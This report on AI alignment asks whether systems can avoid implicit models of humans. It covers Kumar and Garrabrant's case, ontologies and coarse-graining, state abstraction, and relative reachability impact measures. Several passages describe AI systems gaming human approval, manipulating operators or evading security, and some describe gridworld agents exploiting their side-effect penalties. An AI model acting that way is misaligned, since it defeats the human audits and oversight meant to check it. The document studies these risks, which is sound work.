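# Can an AI avoid implicit models of humans? Ontologies, coarse-graining and human values

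## The claim that every practical ontology is implicitly human

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. Because what people want is hard to write down, most methods have the system learn from human approval, choices or records of behaviour, and in doing so it forms some picture of the humans concerned. In this report, a **human model** is any representation in an AI system of human preferences, judgement, thinking or behaviour. Some researchers think that human models make powerful systems more dangerous, and would like systems that lack them. Critics doubt that anyone can build and use such a system, because designers describe the world in terms of objects and states that already reflect what humans notice and care about. On this view, a designer who leaves out the explicit human model still ends up with an **implicit human model**, which is information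 about humans that the system's concepts, task, data or design contain, although nobody put it there as a model of humans.

### The case for leaving humans out

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, published *Thoughts on Human Models* in February 2019. MIRI summarised it in its *February 2019 Newsletter* as a call to prioritise “approaches that work well in the absence of human models”. They had in mind future systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work that humans do.

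Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as giving approval or looking at the result with limited time to think. They use "human model" to mean a model of the judging procedure. A system that aims to satisfy this procedure can succeed without satisfying the preferences behind it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it.

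Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AGI that is to design a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger cities, and each time they get a sensible-looking design with supporting metrics and arguments. In Kumar and Garrabrant's view, whether the developers should now give it the real city depends on whether the system models humans. If it models only track, rolling stock and timetables, then a design's looking good to a human is decent evidence that it is good. If it also models what humans approve of, this evidence is weaker, since a bad design that pleases people may be easier to find than a good one.

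Suppose, for illustration, that one design in ten is good, and that inspectors pass nine in ten good designs but only one in twenty bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or two in three. If the system learns to shape its designs to the inspectors' taste, so that six in ten bad ones pass, the probability falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.54), or one in seven. The inspectors are as careful as before and the share of good designs is the same, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this effect using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that should be used to audit them. Rohin Shah, summarising the argument in his Alignment Newsletter, wrote that without a human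 model, human approval can serve as a “test set”, a machine learning term for a check on the system that played no part in shaping it.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models does not make the audit fully independent. Developers who reject a flawed design will debug the system, and over many rounds they may select for a system whose flaws they fail to see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this slow outer selection is much less worrying than a search for approval inside the system itself.

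They also worry about bugs. A faulty system will still use the information it has, though not as its builders intended, so it seems better if it has little information about people. Their simple example is an objective with the wrong sign. This fault would make an abstract puzzle solver do badly at puzzles, but a system that represents human preferences may pursue the opposite of them. OpenAI later had a small accident of this type while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward and of a second term that governs how far the model drifts from ordinary text, so the output stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A reward that didn't use human ratings could not have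 gone wrong in this way.

The next hazard Kumar and Garrabrant list is manipulation. A good psychological model of its operators helps a system hide its activity, get around security or talk the operators into something, and they call human modelling “very close to human manipulation in design space”. One reader thought this sounded like magical thinking, since a police data scientist who fits a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve is nowhere near creating an AI that commits the perfect crime. That objection seems right for crude models of human affairs, but much less so for a detailed model of the people in charge of the system. Garrabrant restated the point in a 2021 conversation with Shah. He suggested that overseers might learn to tell a system that thinks about physics from one that thinks about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system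 models people for a legitimate purpose or in order to manipulate them. By then he considered this the best reason to keep human models out, and he noted that the 2019 text did not contain it.

A system that accurately encodes human values and cares about them also gives outsiders something to threaten. A commenter objected that any agent with goals has this problem, whether or not it has bugs. The last two hazards are more speculative. One is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computation. A detailed enough model of a human might share whatever makes humans matter. The other is that, since humans pursue goals, a system that predicts them well may develop a part that pursues its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think the extra risk of such unexpected agents is small.

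They found little practical research that avoided human models. One example they gave was **impact measures**, which penalise an agent according to how much it changes the world, to prevent harmful side effects. They also listed obstacles to more such research. It is unclear how to specify a useful task, or how to use a powerful theorem prover to improve the future, without some appeal to what humans want. Shah was more sceptical, and thought that because people want very specific behaviour, a system that has absorbed enough information to produce it will have a human model anyway, “maybe implicit”.

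On implicit models, Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded that even seemingly independent tasks “leak at least a little information about their origins in human ...”. A transit system exists to carry humans, so it is hard to state the task without modelling them at all. Puzzles are more abstract, but a set of puzzles still contains information about whoever devised it, especially if that person tuned the puzzles to stand in for a more human problem.

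The admission is awkward for them because they conclude elsewhere in the same text that human modelling should be done very well to the extent that it is a good idea, and not at all to the extent that it is a bad one. An implicit human model satisfies neither half of that advice, because the system models humans without anyone having taken care over the model.

### A room described twice

The objection depends on the meaning of *ontology*. *Ontologies in Design* (2025), a paper on the role of ontologies in AI design, follows the historian of science Ian Hacking in using the word to get at what we “allow ourselves to talk about”. An AI agent's **ontology** is the set of objects, properties and states it uses to describe the world.

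An ordinary room can be described with different ontologies. One contains a lamp that is on or off, a door that is open or shut and a vase that is whole or broken, which gives eight possible states. Another contains molecules, and a state is a list of the positions and velocities of every molecule in the room, including those in the walls, the lamp and the vase. In a room of fifty cubic metres, the air alone has roughly 10^27 molecules. Both descriptions can be true at once. The first results from the second by **coarse-graining**, which means treating many detailed states as one by ignoring their differences. Formally, a coarse-graining is a function *f* that takes each detailed state *s* to a group *f*(*s*). Here, two arrangements of molecules fall into the same group if the lamp, the door and the vase are the same in both, even if the air molecules are in different places.

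Now suppose a robot has a task in this room, and its designer adds an impact measure so that it does no needless damage. In a simple version the robot maximises

*R*(*s*) − λ · *d*(*f*(*s*), *f*(*b*))

where *R* is the reward for the task, *b* is a baseline, for example the state in which the robot found the room, *d* is some distance between states and λ sets the weight of the penalty. No term in the formula mentions a human. But the robot's conduct depends heavily on *f*. If *f* keeps every molecule, then rolling across the floor stirs the air and changes nearly everything, as would standing still, since air moves by itself. A broken vase hardly adds to the total. If *f* keeps the lamp, the door and the vase, rolling about is free and breaking the vase costs something, which is what the designer wanted. If the designer forgot to list the vase, breaking it is free as well. A clock on the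 wall makes a different sort of trouble. If *f* keeps the time, every later state differs from the baseline whatever the robot does, so the designer has to decide that the reading of the clock does not count.

In a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a reason to doubt that one can avoid choosing *f* by defining what people care about directly over the detailed states. An agent that maximises expected utility maximises E[*u*(*X*)], where *X* stands for variables in the agent's own model of the world, so its utility is a function of those variables and not of the world's state. Somebody who would be sorry about the vase cares about a variable in their own model of the room, and a list of molecules doesn't include that variable. A measure that registers such losses therefore needs a way to relate the molecules to the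 variable.

### The exchange over implicit ontologies

The sharpest version of the objection came in a short exchange between a critic and a defender in the comments under Kumar and Garrabrant's post.

The critic argued that it is generally infeasible to avoid modelling humans at least implicitly, because “basically any practical ontology we use is implicitly human”. The one exception might be quantum field theory, the physics of elementary particles and their interactions, “and even that is not clear”. The critic's evidence was work on measuring side effects, which Kumar and Garrabrant had counted as human-free. These methods look independent of humans, but the proposals the critic had seen generally depend on a coarse-graining of states. They must at least remove time from the state somehow, and they also tend to group states by what humans value. If researchers were serious about avoiding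 implicit human models, the critic added, one would expect them to spend a lot of effort on measures of quantum entanglement and on decoherence (the process by which contact with the surroundings makes quantum effects disappear from view), but they were not doing so.

This large claim rests on a single example, and its first half can be read in two ways. It may mean that the ontologies people write down bear the marks of the people who wrote them, which is close to a truism and no problem for anyone who lets a machine learn its own. Or it may mean that any ontology good enough for practical use must carry information about humans, whoever or whatever arrives at it. Nothing in the comment establishes that. Chairs are plausibly a human category, since a being without knees would not have thought of them, but electrons may belong in any description that predicts well. A participant in the discussion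 of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post about how far an AI's concepts would resemble ours, makes roughly this distinction. This participant would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an advanced AI, but expects its concepts to resemble human ones less as they come to concern affordances and actions, meaning what one can do with things. If that is correct, a practical ontology would be shaped by the needs of the agent using it and need not be a human one.

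The second half of the critic's claim, about side effects, is stronger, as the robot in the room shows. Somebody has to supply *f*, the formula doesn't specify how, and the choices that make the robot behave sensibly are the ones that track what people would mind. This may not be true of every published impact measure, so each has to be checked separately. Another commenter made a similar complaint, that most of the supposedly human-free proposals require at least a partial specification of human preferences.

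The defender did not dispute any of this. The goal, the defender answered, is to avoid particular hazards, and human-independence is not an end in itself. If someone's notion of “human-independent” implies that only the concepts of fundamental physics are safe, then that person has picked the wrong notion and should go back to the concrete reasons for wanting to avoid human models in the first place. The defender then gave examples of what one might actually want from a system:

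- It never has thoughts such as “what kind of agent built me?”
- It has such thoughts, but never arrives at conclusions specific to humans, for instance that its designer has a very small working memory or is prone to the clustering illusion (the habit of seeing patterns in random data).
- It never reasons about powerful optimisation processes in general. This might also discourage it from modifying itself in bad ways or building dangerous successors.
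- It spends its thinking only on problems in one field, such as biochemistry or electrical engineering.

Different approaches could aim at different subsets of these four conditions, depending on what their proponents consider feasible. This is a good partial answer. A biochemistry system that takes its concepts from human textbooks could meet the last condition, and perhaps also the first and third, and its implicitly human ontology would then be no cause for alarm. But the defender did not explain how to meet any of the four conditions, and in another comment on the same page, a participant who favoured avoiding human models conceded that nobody yet knew how to formalise an idea like permitting only certain domains of thought.

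The critic replied that quantum field theory was meant as a benchmark, not a standard that systems should meet. It is a description free of human models, so human modelling may have entered a proposal wherever the proposal departs from it. The critic added that coarse-graining is one such place, and that Goodhart's law can cause problems there because an agent under pressure will exploit whatever differences the grouping ignores.

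The critic also warned that trying to reduce human modelling could backfire. Systems vary in how much human modelling they do and how explicit it is, and competitive systems may exist only for some combinations of the two. If developers push hard to reduce the total, they may arrive at systems that do less human modelling but do most of it in implicit ways that are hard to understand. This could be worse than the starting point, because developers at least know about an explicit model of human approval and can try to inspect it. The critic offered this as a possibility and gave no example. Whether the amount of human modelling and its explicitness are linked in this way is an empirical question that a comment thread could not settle.

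The defender largely agreed on this point, calling the trade-offs “the huge central difficulty” and saying that sufficiently capable AGI seems enormously harder to reach in time without cutting major corners on safety. They still differed, mostly in emphasis. The critic expected the tension between safety and usefulness to remain however the terms were defined, while the defender thought better terms would at least show which parts of the tension mattered.

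### Three kinds of human dependence

The critic and the defender were partly talking about different things. “Implicitly human” can describe at least three relations between a system and people. Neither side distinguished these relations or used the names given below.

**Information about people** is content that would help a system predict or influence humans. In the room, it would be a record of when the owner comes home, or the owner's ratings of the robot's past work.

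**Selection by human interests** means keeping or dropping distinctions according to what humans care about. A list of what is in a room includes the vase because somebody would miss it, and leaves out the dust behind the door because nobody would. A burglar and the owner would list the same room differently because they care about different things.

**Selection by human senses and scale** means keeping or dropping distinctions according to what humans can perceive or handle. The list includes objects that a person could see and pick up, but no individual molecules. A dog would divide the room much more by smell, whatever its interests.

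Nearly all the 2019 hazards require information about people. To pass an inspection with a bad design, a system must know something about what inspectors accept. To manipulate its operators, it must know how they respond. Mind crime needs a model so detailed that it might itself matter morally, and unexpected agents are supposed to arise from predicting agents. A list of three things in a room gives a system almost none of this information. If the designer picked the lamp, the door and the vase from a thousand features, there were about 166 million possible choices, so the list can carry at most a little over 27 bits of information about the designer, less than it takes to store four characters of plain text. A system that already knew a great deal about people might use those bits to work out which familiar sort of person it was dealing with, but a system that knew nothing about people would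 not be able to infer human psychology from them.

The coarse-graining objection, by contrast, is mainly about selection. Grouping states by what humans value is explicitly selection by human interests. Describing the room by its furniture rather than its molecules owes at least as much to human senses and scale, and so does the contrast with quantum field theory, which concerns things no human can see or handle. The defender could therefore grant nearly everything the critic said and still regard the 2019 programme as intact, because an ontology can be entirely human in what it singles out yet contain almost nothing that would help a system deceive anyone.

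The separation is not perfectly clean, though. If the same sign error occurs in the impact measure, making λ negative, the robot earns reward for changing whatever *f* keeps. It then changes the lamp, the door and the vase, which are on the list because people care about them, though the robot doesn't need to know why they are there. Choosing what *f* keeps according to human interests can therefore make a bug worse in the same way Kumar and Garrabrant feared human models could.

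The same problem affects audits. If the designer and the inspector have the same interests and senses, they will tend to leave out the same things, and damage to something neither of them thought of will pass both the impact measure and the inspection. Suppose the robot's quickest route scrapes insulation off a cable under the carpet. The penalty stays at zero because the cable is not on the list, and the inspector sees a tidy room and finds nothing wrong.

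## State abstraction: which distinctions an agent may drop

The robot's designer defined *f* by listing the furniture. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, have looked for more principled ways to choose such a function. They call the resulting grouping of states a **state abstraction**, and it is useful because an agent can plan much faster over a few groups than over billions of separate states. If some rule produced a usable abstraction without considering what anyone wants, the critic's claim about coarse-graining would be much weaker.

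### Why similarity is not enough

Grouping similar states together gives an agent no guidance until someone decides which properties count, as Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 with his **ugly duckling theorem**. If we treat a property (or predicate) as the set of objects that have it, then two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, allow eight predicates: one true of nothing, three true of a single bird, three true of two birds and one true of all three. A and B share two of these, the one true of just A and B and the one true of all three birds. A and C also share two, as do B and C. By this count, the duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as the swans resemble each other. With *n* objects there are 2^n predicates, and any two distinct objects share 2^(n−2) of them.

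The same holds if the objects are states of the room. A state with a whole vase and a state with a broken one share as many predicates as two states that differ only in the position of one air molecule.

In practice, nobody gives every predicate equal weight. People give "has a long neck" more weight than "is either A or C". The theorem doesn't specify these weights, which determine how similar two things are. The psychologist Douglas Medin and his colleagues observed that a zebra is more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse if stripes are given enough weight.

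Favouring predicates with short definitions does not settle the weights, because which definition is shorter depends on the vocabulary one starts with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word **"grue"** to show this. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some fixed future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. "Green" looks simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date and green otherwise) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date.

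Goodman's answer was that "green" has a record of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. This is a fact about human practice, so it supports the critic. Another answer relies less on human practice: a sensor that responds to wavelengths of light can detect green by itself, whereas a grue detector would also need a clock. This breaks the symmetry between green and grue, but only for an agent with that sort of sensor.

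### A door and a wall

A better rule for an agent with a goal is to ignore any difference that doesn't matter to the goal. To state this rule exactly, researchers describe the agent's problem as a **Markov decision process** (MDP). *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, defines an MDP as having five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function *P* that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function *R*, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An abstraction is a coarse-graining *f* of the states.

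**Bisimulation** is the strictest well-known way of applying the rule. According to the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ belong in the same group if, for every action *a*, both of these conditions hold:

- *R*(*s*₁, *a*) = *R*(*s*₂, *a*), so the action earns the same reward in both states.
- For every group *G*, the total probability of moving into *G* is the same from *s*₁ as from *s*₂.

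The second condition refers to the groups it is supposed to define, but an algorithm can still compute them. It starts by grouping all states with equal rewards. If two states in a group differ in their chances of reaching some group, it splits them up, and it repeats this until no more splits are needed.

Suppose a room has a door, which is open or closed, and a wall, which is red or blue, so the room has four possible states. The agent can push the door, which switches it between open and closed, paint the wall the other colour, or wait. The wall's colour has no effect on the door.

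If the agent earns 1 whenever the door is open and 0 otherwise, bisimulation gives two groups, door open and door closed. The two states in each group earn the same reward, and each action leads from both of them into the same group, so the agent can ignore the wall's colour. If the reward is instead 1 only when the door is open *and* the wall is red, the other three states all earn 0 and start in one group. But painting takes the agent from open-and-blue to the rewarded state, pushing takes it there from closed-and-red, and no single action takes it there from closed-and-blue. Bisimulation therefore keeps all four states separate. If the reward is always the same, one group is enough, and the agent can ignore even the door without losing any reward.

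The room's dynamics rule out most ways of grouping its states, and the reward selects among the rest. Four states can be divided into groups in fifteen ways, and ten of these violate the second condition whatever the reward is. For instance, an agent cannot merge the two open states while keeping closed-and-red apart from closed-and-blue, because a push would then lead from one group to two different groups depending on the colour. The five groupings that survive are all states together, by door, by colour, all four apart, and one that puts open-and-red with closed-and-blue and the remaining two states with each other. This last grouping is consistent, though it looks as artificial as Goodman's "grue". Pushing and painting each move the agent from one group to the other, and waiting leaves it where it is. A designer who rewarded the agent for being in open-and-red or closed-and-blue would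 get exactly this grouping.

When a person writes the reward, human interests determine which distinctions the agent keeps. The person also influences the abstraction earlier, by describing the room as a door and a wall. Bisimulation could in principle start from molecules, but someone would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules count as an open door and earn the reward.

A bisimulation based on the task reward creates a worse difficulty for an impact measure, because it discards changes that don't affect the task reward, and most side effects are changes of this kind. Suppose the robot is rewarded for crossing the room, and the vase isn't in the way. States with the vase whole and states with it broken then go into the same group, unless the shards would puncture a tyre. To make the penalty cover the vase, a designer must include the vase in the reward or find a rule for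 *f* that doesn't use this reward.

### The hierarchy of abstractions

Bisimulation preserves more than an agent needs to act well. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five types of abstraction and orders them from finest to coarsest. The table follows that order and gives the results as Walsh and colleagues restate them. Planning here means using the grouped model to compute a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Q-learning is a standard way to learn the value of each action from experience.

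| What the groups preserve | Planning over the groups | Q-learning over the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal choices, but the learned values may never settle unless behaviour stays fixed |
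| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can be suboptimal |

All five refer to reward. The first does so directly, and the next three use values, which are expected sums of discounted rewards. The last depends only on which action is best, and that is defined relative to a reward function. Researchers commonly treat the first type as the same as bisimulation, although a 2025 paper, *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds*, distinguishes the two and finds bisimulation coarser.

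Even with a fixed reward, the designer can choose how much the abstraction preserves about the worse actions. Walsh and colleagues give an example in a small grid world where each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, change the colour or change the counter, and the penalty for changing the colour is larger for some colours than for others. They compare three abstractions, all of which drop the counter. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action must keep the colour, because the penalty for changing it depends on it. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour, because neither depends on it. One that preserves only the best action keeps only the horizontal position, and an agent that plans with this abstraction ends up with a bad policy.

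Coarser abstractions are also harder to find. Grouping states by the value of the best action requires knowing that value, which means having already solved the problem the abstraction was meant to make easier. Walsh and colleagues call the time this takes "admittedly daunting" but justify it because the resulting abstraction can be reused. Their algorithm solves several sample problems and keeps only the variables that mattered in at least one of them when it moves to new problems of the same family. This works only if the new problems reward similar things to the old ones.

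Requiring exact equality is also a problem outside toy examples. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that exact abstractions can't merge any states in an environment where no two are quite alike, and they study groupings of states that are nearly alike. Somebody then has to choose how much difference to tolerate within a group. If the tolerance concerns value, this means choosing how much reward one is willing to lose.

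### Predicting observations instead

Bisimulation can be defined without a reward by using what the agent's sensors register in each state instead. The agent then keeps the distinctions it needs to predict its own observations, so the abstraction depends on its sensors rather than on anyone's goal. An agent with a colour camera pointed at the door and the wall needs all four states. An agent with only a contact switch on the door frame needs two, and an agent with no sensors needs one.

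Humans usually choose which distinctions an agent keeps. An ordinary colour camera records red, green and blue light because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so a robot that learns to predict its own video inherits distinctions selected to suit human senses and scale. Engineers do this out of habit, and an agent's distinctions need not come from humans. *The AI is the model*, an essay on how an AI might learn human values, borrows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *umwelt* for the world as a particular organism models it. The essay describes a tick's umwelt as consisting largely of things to climb on and warm-blooded mammals, which the tick recognises by smell and temperature. No human chose these categories, and they presumably make little distinction between a person and a dog. This is evidence against the idea that every practical ontology must carry information about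 humans, though a tick's ontology only has to support a few simple tasks.

A state representation built for prediction also keeps many distinctions that an agent has no use for. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, give the example of a car on a divided freeway. A system that learns by reconstructing what it sees must represent every arrangement of cars on the far side of the barrier, even though those cars cannot reach the agent. Lamb and colleagues also note that a 2019 remake of a 1993 video game takes up 725 times as much storage as the original, though the gameplay is similar. Nearly all of a modern game's data is graphics and sound, and an agent that had to predict the screen would use most of its capacity on them.

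### Keeping what the agent can affect

Lamb and colleagues propose to keep only what they call the **control-endogenous state**: whatever the agent can control, such as an object its arm can move, and whatever affects its control, such as an obstacle. Their method, AC-State, needs no reward. The agent acts, in the simplest version at random. A neural network called an encoder turns each observation *x* into one of a finite number of codes *f*(*x*). The system then takes the code for the present observation and the code for an observation *k* steps later, and tries to infer the first action the agent took in between. Training minimises

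−log *P*(*a*ₜ | *f*(*x*ₜ), *f*(*x*ₜ₊ₖ); *k*)

where *a*ₜ is that action. Among the encoders that do this equally well, the ideal version of the method selects the one with the fewest codes. A light flashing in the background flashes in the same way whatever the arm does, so information about it doesn't help to infer the action, and the pressure for fewer codes removes it.

Lamb and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, and AC-State recovered all nine exactly. A version that looked only one step ahead merged three different positions, and an autoencoder (a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it) merged positions that looked alike. When they put a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys behind an arm, the codes represented the arm and left out the distractions.

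In the room with the door, an agent that can push, paint and wait would keep all four states, because with fewer it could not always tell which action it had taken. Without the paintbrush, it could drop the colour. Lamb and colleagues ran a larger experiment with nine mazes side by side and a separately controlled agent in each. When they trained the system on one agent's actions, it learned that agent's position and discarded the other eight mazes. Training on another agent's actions would make a different maze relevant, even though the pictures are the same.

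The abstraction therefore depends on the actuators, and in practice people choose those too. A household robot has a gripper that suits cups and door handles, which people made to suit hands. An engineer could design a very different body, and evolution has produced many nonhuman ones, but a robot with such a body would be less useful in a house.

To prove their guarantee, Lamb and colleagues assume a finite number of control-endogenous states and deterministic transitions between them. They also assume that the agent can get from any of these states to any other within a bounded number of steps, which, as they note, excludes irreversible changes such as permanent damage to the robot. This also excludes breaking a vase, so the proof does not cover the accidents for which an impact measure is most needed. The method might still work in those cases, but someone would have to show it by experiment.

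*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) also learns by inferring actions, but it uses continuous states and actions, allows random transitions, looks only one step ahead and sets no limit on the number of codes. It acknowledges that its setting differs from that of the earlier proofs in all these respects. Its method is for worlds more like ours than the small, tidy ones those proofs cover, but it has no proof of its own.

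Control-based abstraction chooses distinctions without regard to human interests, but it does nothing to exclude information about people. Lamb and colleagues count as irrelevant only what can never interact with the agent, and an owner who answers when the robot speaks, steps out of its way or switches it off does interact with it. The control-endogenous state then has to include whatever about the owner affects the results of the robot's actions. The robot would acquire this information, which nearly all of Kumar and Garrabrant's hazards require, without a reward, a human rating or any human text. A robot arm alone in a laboratory avoids this because no one is within its reach.

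If an agent can affect nearly everything, and its sensors are good enough to register the effects, abstraction can't simplify its model much. The agent has to keep nearly every distinction, even differences in how the air moves around it.

### Groupings that suit many inquirers

An abstraction's dependence on the agent would matter less if very different agents ended up with much the same groups. The philosopher Franklin-Hall argues in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* that something like this is true of **natural kinds**, which are categories such as proton or neuron that seem to mark real divisions in the world.

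Franklin-Hall defines a natural kind as a category that serves us well and also serves most "neighboring agents", meaning inquirers whose scientific aims and mental capacities differ somewhat from ours. Including these other inquirers avoids a problem with the simpler view that natural kinds are the categories that best serve our own purposes. On that view, if our only aim were to pick out three particular ceiling fans and a certain geranium, those four things would form a natural kind, which is absurd. Franklin-Hall calls natural kinds bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to the same category.

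Whether there are any bottlenecks depends on the world. Franklin-Hall gives two reasons to expect them. The first is that properties come in clusters. An open door lets in light, noise and a draught, so agents that care about light, quiet or still air will all have to keep track of the door, even if none of their rewards is defined in terms of it. The second is that some things play a part in many different systems. Neurons occur in both snails and seals, and they help to explain so many kinds of behaviour that scientists with different questions would each need the category.

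Franklin-Hall gives examples of properties that don't cluster by species. An animal can share certain features of its immune system more closely with members of other species than with some members of its own. The same is true of tooth wear, which depends on where the animal lives. Inquirers who cared only about such properties would have no use for our division into species. Even the classification of chemical elements may depend partly on chemists' interests. Franklin-Hall cites the philosopher Robin Hendry's suggestion that if early chemists had cared more about reaction speeds, they might have classified elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number.

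This is a promising but incomplete reply to the critic. Franklin-Hall presents it as an anti-realist theory, meaning that the facts about natural kinds depend partly on us, and accepts that we decide which agents count as neighbours. An AI with alien goals and sensors may not count as one. The argument also assumes that some features, such as green and blue, are the right ones to start from, so it gives no reason to reject features like grue. Its support consists of well-chosen examples. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) argues that philosophical theories of natural kinds, including Franklin-Hall's, pay too little attention to how scientists actually classify things. That criticism is fair here, because whether different inquirers converge is a question of fact.

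To establish convergence, researchers would need many agents whose rewards, sensors and actuators vary widely and do not all derive from human ones. The agents would have to learn in the same environment from raw signals, ideally scrambled differently for each agent, because a ready-made list of variables would build in the agreement. The researchers could then compare how the agents group states, make the agents less and less like humans, and see where the agreement stops. The history of science is a poor substitute because all scientists have had human senses and most learned from one another. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to replace the survey of agents with a mathematical condition.

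In such an experiment, agents with different goals would probably treat a vase as one object, because its parts move together. They would probably also distinguish a whole vase from a broken one, since shards roll differently and hold no water. But if the vase had belonged to the owner's grandmother, agents that don't care about the owner would have little reason to distinguish it from an exact copy. An impact measure that relied only on widely shared groupings would therefore let a robot swap the two without penalty.

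## Relative reachability: counting states and removing time

If a description of a room records only that a fan is on, the running fan doesn't change the room's state, but if it records the angle of the blades, the state changes constantly. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used this example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to warn that an impact measure may depend heavily on how its designer represents states and measures the distance between them. They rejected the simplest measure they considered, a penalty on the distance between the present state and the starting state, because it would make a robot resist every change in the room, including changes people make. They thought it somewhat better to compare the present state with the state that would have resulted if the robot had stood still.

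*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure that seems to escape the problem, because its basic form uses no distance between states. If any published penalty for side effects is free of human models, this one is a good candidate. Ramana Kumar, who wrote *Thoughts on Human Models* with Garrabrant, co-wrote a later version of the paper.

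### What the agent can still reach

Breaking a vase closes off every future state in which the vase is whole. **Relative reachability** measures how much an agent has closed off in this way. Let *C*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, meaning the highest probability of ever getting from *x* to *y* that any policy can achieve. In a world without chance, it is 1 if there is a way to get there and 0 if there is none. For an actual state *s* and a baseline *b*, the penalty is

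*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*C*(*b*; *y*) − *C*(*s*; *y*), 0)

where the sum runs over every state *y* and |*S*| is the number of states. This is the average loss of reachability, and states that have become easier to reach do not offset the losses. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times *d*, as the robot in the room did. Krakovna and colleagues also define a discounted version, in which a state counts for less the more steps the agent needs to reach it. An agent with this version pays a little even for changes it could reverse.

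Without discounting, the fan is no longer a problem. Even if the state records the angle of the blades, they soon return to every angle, so the agent can still reach every state it could reach before they turned.

Earlier methods penalised an agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. That penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette has no reason to avoid doing other damage. The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage. Two vases, each whole or broken, make four possible states, and an agent can reach all four while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes two states unreachable, for a penalty of 2/4, and breaking the other raises the penalty to 3/4.

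Counting states is not entirely neutral, though. If one of the two vases were a pencil, snapping it would carry the same penalty as breaking the vase. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose a world contains a single vase, and the description specifies which of ten shelves it stands on while it is whole but treats all broken vases alike. Breaking the vase makes ten of the eleven states unreachable, so the penalty is 10/11 instead of 1/2. An object therefore gets more protection if the designer describes its undamaged states in more detail. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value the reachability of some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state a weight, which a system could learn from human feedback, but human interests would then explicitly determine which states count most.

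### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, small grids that an agent moves around one square at a time. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the behaviour the designer wanted and 0 is the behaviour the designer wanted to avoid. In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. An agent without a penalty took the short route and scored 0. So did an agent with the older penalty for being unable to return to the start. Whichever way this agent pushes the box, it ends up on the far side and can't restore the original arrangement, so the penalty gives it no reason to take the longer route. An agent with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

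In the other two worlds, the agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it, and the agent only has to cross the room. When the baseline was the **starting state**, the agent was penalized once the sushi was gone, so it took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the wrong baseline made the agent behave worse than it would have with no safety measure. The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent had no reason to intervene and scored nearly 1.

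In the last world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. Under the inaction baseline, the vase ends up broken. With the discounted measure, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back, because after a rescue the states with a broken vase take a few steps longer to reach. The undiscounted measure avoided this. So did the **stepwise inaction baseline**, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only, because doing nothing once the vase is off the belt leaves it whole.

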